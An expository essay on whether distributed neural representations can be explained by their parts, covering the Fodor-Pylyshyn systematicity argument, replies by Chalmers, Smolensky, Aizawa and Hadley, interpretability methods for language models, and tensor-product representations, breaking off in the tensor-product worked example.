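# Can distributed representations be explained by their parts? The systematicity debate and the interpretability of large models

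## Distributed representations and what it means to explain one by its parts

Today's language models are artificial neural networks, computing systems in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. A trained network usually encodes a word or an idea as a pattern of numbers across hundreds or thousands of units, and the same units help encode other words and ideas. Such a pattern is called a distributed representation. In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers and cognitive scientists argued over whether these patterns can have parts, as a sentence has words, and whether those parts could explain what the network does. Researchers who study how large language models work internally now face the same questions.

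### Units, weights and patterns

Each unit holds a number, its activation. A unit receives the activations of other units, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it came through (a positive or negative number), adds the products, and applies a simple function to the total to get its own activation. Often that function is a threshold, so the unit switches on if the total is high enough. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs improve, and the weights are the network's only long-term memory. An activation vector is the list of activations of a group of units, in a fixed order.

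There are two basic ways to use such a group as a code. In a local code, as Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, defined it, each unit stands for one item. In a distributed code each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps to encode many items. Here are three words in both codes, with invented numbers:

| Word | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
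| cats | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) |
| dogs | (0, 1, 0) | (0.8, 0.9, 0.2) |
| cars | (0, 0, 1) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) |

Suppose a further unit receives the three activations through weights of 1, 1 and −1, and switches on when the total exceeds 1. In the distributed code, "cats" gives it 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.6, "dogs" gives it 1.5 and "cars" gives it −0.6, so it responds only to the animals. Now suppose that training on some fact about cats raises the first two weights by 0.1 each. The totals for "cats" and "dogs" both rise by 0.17, while the total for "cars" rises by only 0.03. In the local code, the same training would change only the first weight and leave the total for "dogs" unchanged. Hinton and colleagues considered this automatic spread one of the main advantages of distributed codes. For example, teaching a network that chimpanzees like onions also raises its estimate that gorillas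 like them.

The drawback is that nobody can interpret the code by assigning a meaning to each unit. The first unit, which means only cats in the local code, is active to some degree for every word in the table in the distributed code.

Real networks can use both codes at once. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) uses the example of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its output code is distributed, with one unit per phonetic feature. For the vowel of "we", the units for "front", "tensed" and "high-frequency" are at 1, while those for "back", "stop" and "nasal" are at 0. Its input code is local. The network takes in seven letters at a time, and each of the seven positions has its own pool of units, one for each possible letter.

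Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer produces a great many vectors. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module computes an update for every token from the vectors at other positions in the text, and a second module, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, computes a further update from each token's own vector. The model adds both updates to the vector that was already there. After layer ℓ, then, a token's vector is its starting vector plus everything that the modules have added so far:

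h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (attention update_k + MLP update_k), for k = 1 to ℓ.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, cite this additive design as one reason transformers lend themselves to analysis. The design produces one vector per token per layer. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on naming the directions found in such vectors, gives the sizes for two openly available models. GPT-2-small has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers.

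### What an explanation by parts has to supply

A compositional explanation of a vector requires three things. The vector must have parts that each make their own contribution to what the whole represents. The same parts must be able to represent something else when arranged differently. And the network's later operations must depend on that arrangement, because otherwise the explanation describes how the vector encodes information but not why the network behaves as it does.

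These demands follow the definition of a symbol system that the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which argues that networks without such parts cannot explain human thought. In the paper, a constituent is a part that itself represents something. Their example of a suitable operation is the inference from "P and Q" to "P". This inference depends only on the form of the whole expression, so it applies to both "A and B" and "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". A system could contain structured expressions and still not meet the definition if its operations did not depend on that structure.

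A representation can be spread over many units without having parts that represent anything. The vector (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) contains three numbers, but none of them has to stand for anything. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a theorist may label a unit "A and B" even though the unit, unlike the label, has no part that means A. Changing the label does not change how the network runs. The same warning applies to a researcher who finds a pattern in a language model and gives it an English name.

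One way to explain a network without appealing to its parts is to explain how it was trained. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that we understand the short recipe (architecture, objective, learning rule) but should not expect an equally short account of the result, because it may not be compressible. Three rules suffice for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a compact set of rules for Go, and a network that has learned countless particular facts about balloons, clowns and so on may have no summary much shorter than itself.

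That is a serious argument against hoping for a complete account, but a weaker one against a partial account. A model's training recipe is the same for the sentences it handles correctly and the ones it gets wrong, so the recipe alone can't explain the difference. Smolensky made a related point in 1990 to colleagues who wanted to leave the coding of sentences to the learning algorithm. He answered that even if a network learns a good code by itself, someone still has to explain how the code works.

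Another approach explains vectors by their overall geometry. In language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, and those for historical years lie along a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived both shapes from word counts in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months appear near each other in text depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them. For simple models that learn one vector per word from such counts, they proved that this symmetry makes the leading coordinates of month number m vary as cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which trace a circle. Further coordinates go through two, three or more cycles a year, with shrinking amplitude. Years don't repeat in a cycle, so their vectors form an open, rippled curve. The predictions also matched the vectors inside large language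 models. At moderate vector sizes, the circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because so many other words vary with the time of year.

This is a real explanation, with a derivation and a test. It explains the position of the vector for May by its relations to the other months, without dividing the vector into constituents. But the circle is the same whether a sentence puts April before May or May before April. Explaining how a model tells those sentences apart also requires an account of how it combines the words.

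### What mechanistic interpretability looks for

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations, but they have no agreed formal definition of a mechanism. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists three assumptions that many of them work with: activations encode the state of internal variables, called "features"; successive layers combine features in structured "circuits"; and the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can, to some degree, understand. In the terms used above, features are candidates for the parts and circuits for the operations, but the list does not include arrangement.

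Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that indicates a concept's presence and influences the behaviour associated with it. In the simplest case, the structure is a direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes concepts as directions and represents several at once by adding them, so an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a direction and each α the strength of its concept. The survey finds good support for the weak form of the hypothesis, which covers only some concepts, and substantial evidence against the strong form, which covers all of them.

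In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A plane has only two directions at right angles to each other, but it can fit three that are 120 degrees apart and overlap somewhat. A space with thousands of dimensions has an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles, and the overlaps do little harm if few features are active at once. Superposition would explain why single units so often respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large models, because units can come to respond to unrelated features even when there are enough dimensions to keep those features apart.

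One way researchers test claims about features is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a weighted sum of activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it, since models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats this distinction as basic.

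Testing for use requires a causal intervention, which means changing the network's internal state to see whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. The most common type is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, gives an example. An experimenter runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", which normally yields "Rome", but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference, and if nothing changes, the relevant information was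 elsewhere.

A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. A successful patch is not enough to establish a circuit, because it can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Disabling a component may change the output for several different reasons, and Hu and colleagues note that later components sometimes partly make up for the loss.

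### The binding problem

The linear representation hypothesis has an awkward consequence for sentences. Take the distributed codes for "cats" and "dogs" from the table, give "chase" the vector (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), and encode "cats chase dogs" by adding:

(0.9, 0.8, 0.1) + (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) + (0.8, 0.9, 0.2) = (1.9, 1.8, 1.0).

"Dogs chase cats" gives (1.9, 1.8, 1.0) as well. Addition ignores order, so the sum preserves which words occurred but loses who chased whom. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of sentences and notes that the same problem arises in arithmetic with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. Longer sentences make the problem worse. *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) points out that "The smart girl saw the gray elephant" has the same sum as "The smart elephant saw the gray girl". Any other ordering of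 those words has that sum too.

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, which postpones the difficulty until one vector has to carry information about several words and their roles. The vector the model uses to predict the next word often has to carry this information.

The binding problem is how a network can record what goes with what. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. Hinton and colleagues illustrated it with dots on a plane, where one group of units encodes a dot's horizontal position and another encodes its vertical position. Two dots shown at once, at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), activate exactly the same units as dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁).

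Coding horizontal and vertical position in separate units causes a problem even with a single dot. Suppose an output unit should switch on for (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) but stay off for (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). Let a₁ and a₂ be the weights from the horizontal units, b₁ and b₂ the weights from the vertical units, and θ the threshold. Switching on for the first two positions requires a₁ + b₁ > θ and a₂ + b₂ > θ, so the four weights must add up to more than 2θ. Staying off for the other two requires a₁ + b₂ ≤ θ and a₂ + b₁ ≤ θ, so the same four weights must add up to no more than 2θ. No choice of weights and threshold can meet both requirements.

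One remedy is to give every combination its own code. For the dots, this means one unit for each point on a grid, so 100 steps in each direction require 10,000 units instead of 200. Hinton and colleagues called the method "very expensive". NETtalk could use it because 26 letters in seven places need only 182 units. A network that handles sentences this way needs a separate vector for every word in every position, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. Adding these vectors does distinguish the two chases. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 20 positions, the network needs 50,000 × 20 = 1,000,000 vectors. If it could store words and positions separately and combine them when required, it would need only 50,000 + 20 = 50,020. At Llama-3.1-8B's vector size, the first method takes 4.1 billion numbers and the second 205 million, in a model with about 8 billion weights.

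McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to use the million-vector method because it requires so many vectors, but the number alone may not rule it out. Superposition allows far more directions than dimensions, and sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into sums of learned directions, have already extracted millions of features from language models. Learning the vectors is a bigger problem. If the vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are unrelated, whatever training teaches the network about one does nothing for the other, and a word that never occurred as a subject in training has no usable subject vector. The method also loses the part that would be most useful in an explanation, because cats-as-subject is a single item that does not have "cats" as a constituent.

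The alternative is to compute the code for a word-in-position from a code for the word and a code for the position. Hinton and colleagues proposed this in outline, and Smolensky supplied a general recipe, the tensor product, which multiplies the two vectors. This avoids the need for a million vectors, but Hinton and colleagues noticed immediately that the combined pattern does not contain the word's own pattern as a part. Someone who searched the sentence's vector for the vector of "cats" may not find it. They could still correctly describe the sentence's vector by its words and their positions without having shown that the network's behaviour depends on either.

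A description by parts can fit a system's behavior without explaining it. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells an example of this from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A language has 10 names and 10 predicates, and so 100 possible sentences. One speaker knows the 20 meanings and a rule for combining them, while another has learned what each of the 100 sentences means as a separate fact. The two behave identically on those sentences, and a description by names and predicates fits both, but it explains only the first speaker's behavior. Evans's test was to teach each speaker one sentence containing a new name and see whether they understood the nine other sentences containing that name. For a trained network, whose internal states researchers can inspect and change, the questions are whether the vectors it computes can be described in terms of parts and, if so,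 whether that description explains what the network does or only redescribes it.

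## The argument from systematicity

Evans's second speaker, who learned 100 sentences as 100 separate facts, is like someone who has memorised a phrase book. Such a person may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who give the phrase-book example, called this property systematicity: the ability to understand or think one thing comes with the ability to understand or think certain others. They concluded that mental representations must have parts. This meant that connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units, had to either leave systematicity unexplained or rebuild the symbol systems they hoped to replace.

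### What makes an architecture classical

Fodor and Pylyshyn call an architecture classical if it meets two conditions. First, its representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Each representation is either atomic or complex, and the meaning of a complex one depends on what its constituents mean and how they are combined. Second, its operations apply to representations because of their form, as in the inference from "P and Q" to "P".

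They mean both conditions literally. In a classical brain the constituents correspond to physical states, and those states and their relations cause the behaviour. They describe the required mapping recursively. Let F(A) be the brain state that encodes the symbol A, and let B be some physical relation between brain states. Then

F(P & Q) = B(F(P), F(Q)),

and the same relation applies again at the next level up, so that F((A & B) & C) = B(B(F(A), F(B)), F(C)). The formula doesn't say what B is. In particular, it doesn't require the states for P and Q to sit side by side, and an ordinary computer may scatter the pieces of one expression across its memory.

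The definition of a classical system is looser than many connectionists assumed. Such a system can run many operations at once, and it needs no central processor. It doesn't need explicitly written rules either, since an engineer can wire the whole program into the machine. Only the data, the expressions that the machine transforms, must be explicit. Finding no stored rules of grammar inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network is non-classical.

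### Labels, distributed codes and features

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that both infer A from "A & B". The first has a tape and writes P whenever an expression of the form "P & Q" appears there. The second is a network in which a node labelled "A & B" excites a node labelled "A". The expression "A & B" on the tape contains an "A", but the "A & B" node in the network only causes activity in the "A" node and does not contain it. Changing the symbols on the tape changes what the first machine does, while relabelling the nodes does not change what the network does. The labels can still influence an engineer who is deciding how to wire the network.

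Many connectionists thought distributed codes escaped this criticism, because a pattern over many units has parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn disagreed, because those parts need not represent anything. A pattern over a thousand units can be as atomic as a single unit, so they thought the choice between local and distributed codes hardly mattered to their argument.

In some networks the units have meanings of their own, so the concept CUP might be a pattern over features such as "has a handle". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that "has a handle" is not a part of CUP in the way that "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary". It is more like part of a definition, since "is an unmarried man" defines "is a bachelor" without being contained in it.

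They also consider giving each word-in-a-role its own feature, the method that needed a million vectors in the example of cats and dogs. The set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient} does differ from {Mary-agent, loves, John-patient}. The trouble starts with two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" becomes {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}, and three other thoughts have exactly the same features:

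- John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary.
- John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally.
- John hates Sally and Bill loves Mary.

More specific features, such as one for being the one who loves Mary, would distinguish these. But then the number of basic features approaches the number of sentences in the language. Even these features would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". Building the complicated features from simpler ones by rule could avoid these problems, but Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that this brings back the combinatorial syntax the features were supposed to replace.

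### Four arguments for structure

The oldest of their arguments comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics and concerns productivity. English has no longest sentence, since a speaker can always add another clause, and a finite mind can have this unlimited capacity only if it builds new representations out of old ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) can be given more memory, in the form of tape, without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and so makes it a different machine. This was a fair description of the networks of 1988 but fits a transformer less well, because a transformer applies the same weights to any number of tokens, up to its maximum text length.

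Connectionists denied that human capacities are infinite. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leaders of the movement, pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that other nested sentences are easy, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. They also noted that people do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit comes from memory rather than grammar. Still, they agreed to leave productivity aside and look for an argument that didn't depend on infinite capacities.

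Systematicity provides an argument that sentences have parts. Suppose English allows sentences made of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, and that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb. Then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences, and anyone who has mastered the grammar has mastered all four. If sentences had no parts, understanding one would no more help someone understand another than understanding "rabbit" helps them understand "tree".

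Fodor and Pylyshyn then extend the argument from language to thought. People who understand a sentence can think the thought it expresses, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl must also be able to think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by proposing that the two mental representations consist of the same parts. They expect animal thought to have this property too, and think it would be odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. They cite no experiments for this, and say only that they are "prepared to bet" on it.

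A third argument is that the parts must keep their meanings from one sentence to another. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding that "the man kicked the bucket" is about a death, and English would not be systematic if every sentence were an idiom like this. Some connectionists suggested that a word's meanings in different contexts need only resemble one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn tested this on an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference works because "slower than" means the same relation each time. If the relations were merely similar, someone would have to explain what kind of similarity keeps the inference valid. It isn't enough for the relations to be transitive, because "furrier than" is transitive too, and nothing about the speed of turtles follows from rabbits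 being furrier than Ferraris.

The last argument is about inferential coherence. People who infer P from "P and Q and R" also infer it from "P and Q". A classical system explains this easily, since one operation detaches a conjunct in both cases. In a network with atomic nodes, the two inferences depend on separate connections, so one could build a network that simplifies premises with three or five conjuncts but not those with two or four. Human minds don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn regarded the arguments from systematicity, compositionality and inference as much the same argument. Structured representations make gaps in ability unlikely, so only a theory without them needs a special explanation for why the gaps don't occur.

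### The dilemma and the levels it depends on

This creates a dilemma for connectionism. If a network's representations have no constituents, its architecture allows it to represent that John loves Mary without being able to represent that Mary loves John, so it does not explain systematicity. If its representations do have constituents, and its operations depend on how those constituents are arranged, the network meets both conditions for a classical architecture. It then implements a classical system, and that system explains the thinking. Brian McLaughlin, who later defended the argument, writes in *Systematicity redux* (2009) that connectionism is either inadequate as a theory of cognitive architecture or no alternative to a language of thought, the classical system of sentence-like mental symbols.

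Fodor and Pylyshyn considered an intermediate position, in which representations have constituents but one thought leads to another only by association, because the two have often occurred together. They compared a theorist in this position to someone with "the can but not the opener". Association does not depend on how a thought's constituents fit together, so the constituents would not affect which thought comes next.

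The second horn depends on a claim about levels of explanation. Science describes the world at many levels, such as atoms, molecules and rivers. In their view, a level is cognitive if its states represent something. A theory of cognitive architecture describes the basic operations on those states, much as a user's manual would for a computer. Lower levels may look completely different. Their example is the VAX, a common computer of the time. Electrically, it is a network of elements that excite one another past thresholds, with activity almost everywhere at once. At the level where its states represent something, it runs a program on symbols. A brain could likewise be a connectionist network at the level of neurons and a classical system at the level of thoughts.

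Fodor and Pylyshyn used this distinction against most of the advantages that connectionists claimed for networks. One was that networks keep working after damage to a few units. They answered that a classical computer would too if its memory spread each symbol over enough physical space. Damage resistance and absolute speed are properties of the hardware. On this view, psychologists learn no more about thinking from a network that implements a classical system than geologists learn about mountains from a molecular theory.

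That conclusion depends on how closely the two levels match. If the symbolic description captures the network's behaviour exactly, the lower level adds nothing to the psychology, but if the match is rough, the network is needed to explain some of the behaviour, including many of the errors. Smolensky held that the match is rough. Fodor and McLaughlin replied that the parts he described were not actually present in his networks and so could not cause anything.

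"Mere implementation" would disappoint anyone who wanted a new theory of the mind, but it would greatly help researchers in mechanistic interpretability. A language model that implemented a classical system would have parts, an arrangement of those parts, and operations that use the arrangement, which is all that a compositional explanation requires. Most of the remaining work would be finding the physical relation that Fodor and Pylyshyn left open.

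### Does the argument prove too much?

Everyone in this debate agreed that a network can implement a Turing machine, and that a Turing machine can have representations with constituents. *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) used these two facts against the argument. As Chalmers reads it, the argument has two steps. The first is that a network with one node per concept cannot have a compositional semantics, and the second is that distributing the concepts changes nothing. Since every network uses local or distributed codes, if the argument worked, no network could have a compositional semantics, including those that implement classical systems. But those networks do have one, so something in the argument must be wrong.

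Chalmers compares Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument to a scientist's proof that life cannot arise on any planet. When told that there is life on Earth, she accepts this and says she has proved that there is no life anywhere else. But her proof did not treat Earth as an exception, and a change that allows for life on Earth may well allow for life on other planets too. Fodor and Pylyshyn could likewise add an exception for classical implementations, but they would then have to show that it doesn't also cover other distributed networks.

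One can also read the argument as a claim about all non-classical systems, that no system without classical constituents can support compositional meaning. This version exempts any system that has such constituents, including a network that implements them. Chalmers objected that its main premise assumes what needed proof, and that it makes the long discussion of networks pointless.

Fodor and Pylyshyn have a better defence than he allows. They say outright that a network can have a combinatorial syntax if it implements a Turing machine, and their account of levels explains why this case is different. Their argument concerns items with content, which in such a network are the symbols on the simulated tape. The nodes they proved to be atomic belong to the level below.

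This defence clears them of contradiction but does not answer Chalmers's more specific point. They showed that a distributed pattern can be atomic, but to exclude distributed networks that do not implement a classical system, they needed to argue that it must be, and they did not. Chalmers also explains how distributed codes differ from local ones. In a local code, each concept stays at one node, so concepts can be combined only by activating several nodes together, which loses their order. In a Turing machine, a symbol can appear on different squares of the tape, depending on what it is combining with. Distributed codes can do something similar, because the pattern for "John" can change with John's role in the sentence. We can therefore find out whether a given network's patterns have constituents only by examining that network.

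### Does a classical architecture guarantee systematicity?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa turned the challenge round and asked whether classical theories meet it themselves. Phillips (2007), in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, a review of Aizawa's book, gives a small grammar that is useful here:

- Sentence → Subject loves Object
- Subject → John or Mary
- Object → John or Mary

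A grammar that lets "John" and "Mary" each be the subject or object of "loves" produces both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". If we remove "Mary" as a possible subject and "John" as a possible object, the grammar still builds sentences from parts, and the parts keep their meanings, but it produces only "John loves Mary".

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes Aizawa's example of a machine with the names John, Mary and Jane. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the three reversals. A rule that the lover's name must come earlier in the list John, Mary, Jane than the loved one's would produce this pattern. The machine is perfectly compositional but not at all systematic, so the constituents alone do not explain systematicity.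 Fodor and Pylyshyn's derivation relies heavily on the extra assumption that the same noun phrases can be subjects and objects.

Aizawa (1997), in *Explaining Systematicity*, argued that a theory does not explain systematicity if it needs an extra assumption that has no independent support. He drew this standard from the history of astronomy. Planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, accounted for this by giving each planet an additional small circle to move on, which he had no other reason to believe in. In Copernicus's system, the backward motion follows from the Earth and the planets all going round the Sun. Aizawa concluded that connectionism as such does not explain systematicity. Connectionists can describe networks that are systematic, but they have to add the restriction to those networks as a separate assumption. He reached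 the same conclusion about classicism.

A classicist could reply that the extra assumption is true of English and has independent support. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never distinguish between the kinds of phrase that can be subjects and those that can be objects. This evidence supports the assumption for language but doesn't explain why thought should follow the same pattern. Phillips instead wonders whether the standard is too high, since an example from planetary motion may not suit cognitive science, and a theory that combines classical and connectionist components may need its own standard.

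Classicism still has one advantage. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, separates two facts about thoughts such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". A thinker who couldn't have one couldn't have the other, and both thoughts are about the same people and relation. Thoughts could depend on each other in this way without sharing content. One can imagine a creature that could think that John loves Mary only if it could also think that the cat is on the mat. Shared constituents explain why real thinkers aren't like that, because losing the concept of John removes exactly the thoughts that are about John. A theory with one unstructured symbol per thought has no such explanation.

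### How systematic is human thought?

Other critics doubted the premise. In *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues argue that human thinking is much more sensitive to context than a pure symbol system would be. People read "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" without noticing that "flies" and "like" have different grammatical roles in the two sentences. In the Wason selection task, people must decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most find this easy when the rule is that drinkers must be over 21, but do far worse when the rule has the same logical form and abstract content.

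The standard reply distinguishes competence from performance. On this view, people can reason systematically, but fatigue, limited memory or an unfamiliar presentation can prevent them from showing it. O'Reilly and colleagues answer that engineers built symbolic AI systems to have as few of these limitations as possible, yet these systems still had great difficulty with common sense.

The Wason task is a real problem for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from inference, which predicts that people will handle inferences of the same form in the same way. The sentence about fruit flies is less of a problem, because someone who understands both sentences has given them different structures. The example shows that meaning helps people choose a structure, not that they do without one. Neither example describes a person who can think that John loves the girl but can't think that the girl loves John.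 O'Reilly and colleagues themselves accept that people come close to the systematicity of symbol systems in logic, algebra and judgements of grammar, and that the connectionist models of the 1980s did not explain how.

Defenders of the challenge also say that it never required perfect systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that nobody knew exactly how systematic natural languages are, and Fodor wrote in 1987 that "just a little systematicity" would be enough to embarrass his opponents, whose theories were compatible with thought having no systematicity at all. Aizawa therefore restates the challenge as explaining why thought is as systematic as it is. According to Aizawa, McLaughlin treated systematicity as a matter of psychological laws and defended the stronger claim that it extends to all thoughts.

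That stronger claim is harder to defend against counterexamples. Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, points out that someone who can believe that Kim sees a tree may be unable to believe that a tree sees Kim. He proposes restricting the claim to thinking and understanding, since anyone can imagine a cartoon in which a tree sees Kim. He also cites evidence that very young children, in the first stages of learning a language, lack the stronger forms of systematicity.

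### Being systematic and having to be

If systematicity comes in degrees, it should be possible to measure it. Hadley proposed a way in 1994, grading learners by how far a sentence they understand differs from the sentences they learned from. The examples here are invented:

| Grade | What the learner met in training | A new sentence it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Every word in every position it can occupy | "Dogs chase cats", where "dogs" has been a subject before and "cats" an object, but never together |
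| Quasi-systematic | The same, plus some sentences with a clause inside them | "Birds see dogs that chase cats", where each word in the inner clause has had the same position in a simple sentence |
| Strong | Some words in only some of their positions | "Birds chase cats", where "birds" has only ever been an object |

A strongly systematic learner can also handle words in new positions inside embedded clauses. The grades turn a general claim about minds into a test with a specific training set and specific new sentences. The weak test requires new combinations of words but no new positions, so a network could pass it with a separate code for each word in each position. That network would fail the strong test because it would have no trained code for "birds" as a subject. Hadley reports that the linguist David Ingram told him children do pass through stages quite close to these grades.

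An experiment by Chalmers shows how the grades apply. He used a recursive auto-associative memory, a network that learns to compress three patterns into one and to unpack them again. It encoded 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive counterparts, each as a pattern over 13 units. A second network then learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive counterpart without unpacking either. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs, and it got all of the 50 test pairs right. It did equally well from passive to active.

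A table of memorised pairs could not have done that, so the second network was systematic, but only weakly. Each word filled a given position in 25 of the 125 active sentences. With 75 of those sentences chosen at random for training, the second network had almost certainly been trained on every word in every position. The first network had also already learned to encode all 250 sentences, so only the transformation was new.

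By the time Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder published *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), researchers had proposed a number of such networks as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but it was unclear whether any of them met the challenge. Meeting it requires showing that a network can be systematic, which takes only one working example, and also explaining why minds have to be. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already said that a connectionist might decide to build only networks that represent "b loves a" whenever they represent "a loves b", but they wanted to know what mechanism would make this hold in nature. Fodor and McLaughlin repeated the point in 1990, calling the architecture "absolutely indifferent" between a network that pairs "a loves b" with "b loves a" and one that pairs it with something unrelated.

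Hadley thinks this applies a double standard. A machine that stores the symbols "John", "loves" and "Mary" still needs algorithms that combine them in the right ways before it can think that Mary loves John. Classical theorists simply assume that the machine has suitable algorithms. If they may assume this, connectionists may assume that a network has suitable weights. Aizawa's machine supports Hadley, since it differs from a systematic machine only in its program.

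Fodor and McLaughlin ask what would happen if the network were wired differently. Chalmers objects that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. He thinks it is better to ask whether the system would still have become systematic if it had developed in different circumstances. To answer that, we would need to identify a property that makes any network that has it systematic, and explain why networks develop that property under any reasonable conditions.

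An artificial network develops through training. A single trained model that handles new sentences correctly can satisfy the first demand, and researchers can examine its internals to see how. Testing the second demand requires training many models, from different starting weights and on different data, to see whether systematicity appears every time. Even if it did, the result would depend on the architecture, the learning procedure and the data together, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted it to follow from the architecture alone. Chalmers believed that connectionists had already found properties of the first kind, in his own type of network and in Smolensky's tensor products, but that nobody could yet explain how a developing mind would acquire them.

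## Tensor products: how one vector can encode a structure

Adding the vectors for "John", "loves" and "Mary" loses the information about who loves whom. Smolensky, who began this work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, multiplies each word's vector by a vector for the word's role before adding. The result, a tensor-product representation (TPR), records each word's role without separate units for each role. The mathematics is simple enough to check by hand.

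### Fillers, roles and products

The method starts with a decision about the structure. A theorist divides it into roles, such as agent and patient, and fillers, the items that occupy those roles. Every filler gets a vector f and every role a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of every number in f multiplied by every number in r, so the entry in row i and column j is fᵢrⱼ. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these tables:

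T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … = Σ f ⊗ r.

Let John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1), agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences below, so the example leaves it out. A semicolon separates the two rows of each product.

| Sentence | Agent | Patient | Sum T |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | John ⊗ agent = (1, 1; 0, 0) | Mary ⊗ patient = (0, 0; 1, −1) | (1, 1; 1, −1) |
| Mary loves John | Mary ⊗ agent = (0, 0; 1, 1) | John ⊗ patient = (1, −1; 0, 0) | (1, −1; 1, 1) |

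The names alone add up to (1, 1) in both sentences, but the two values of T differ.

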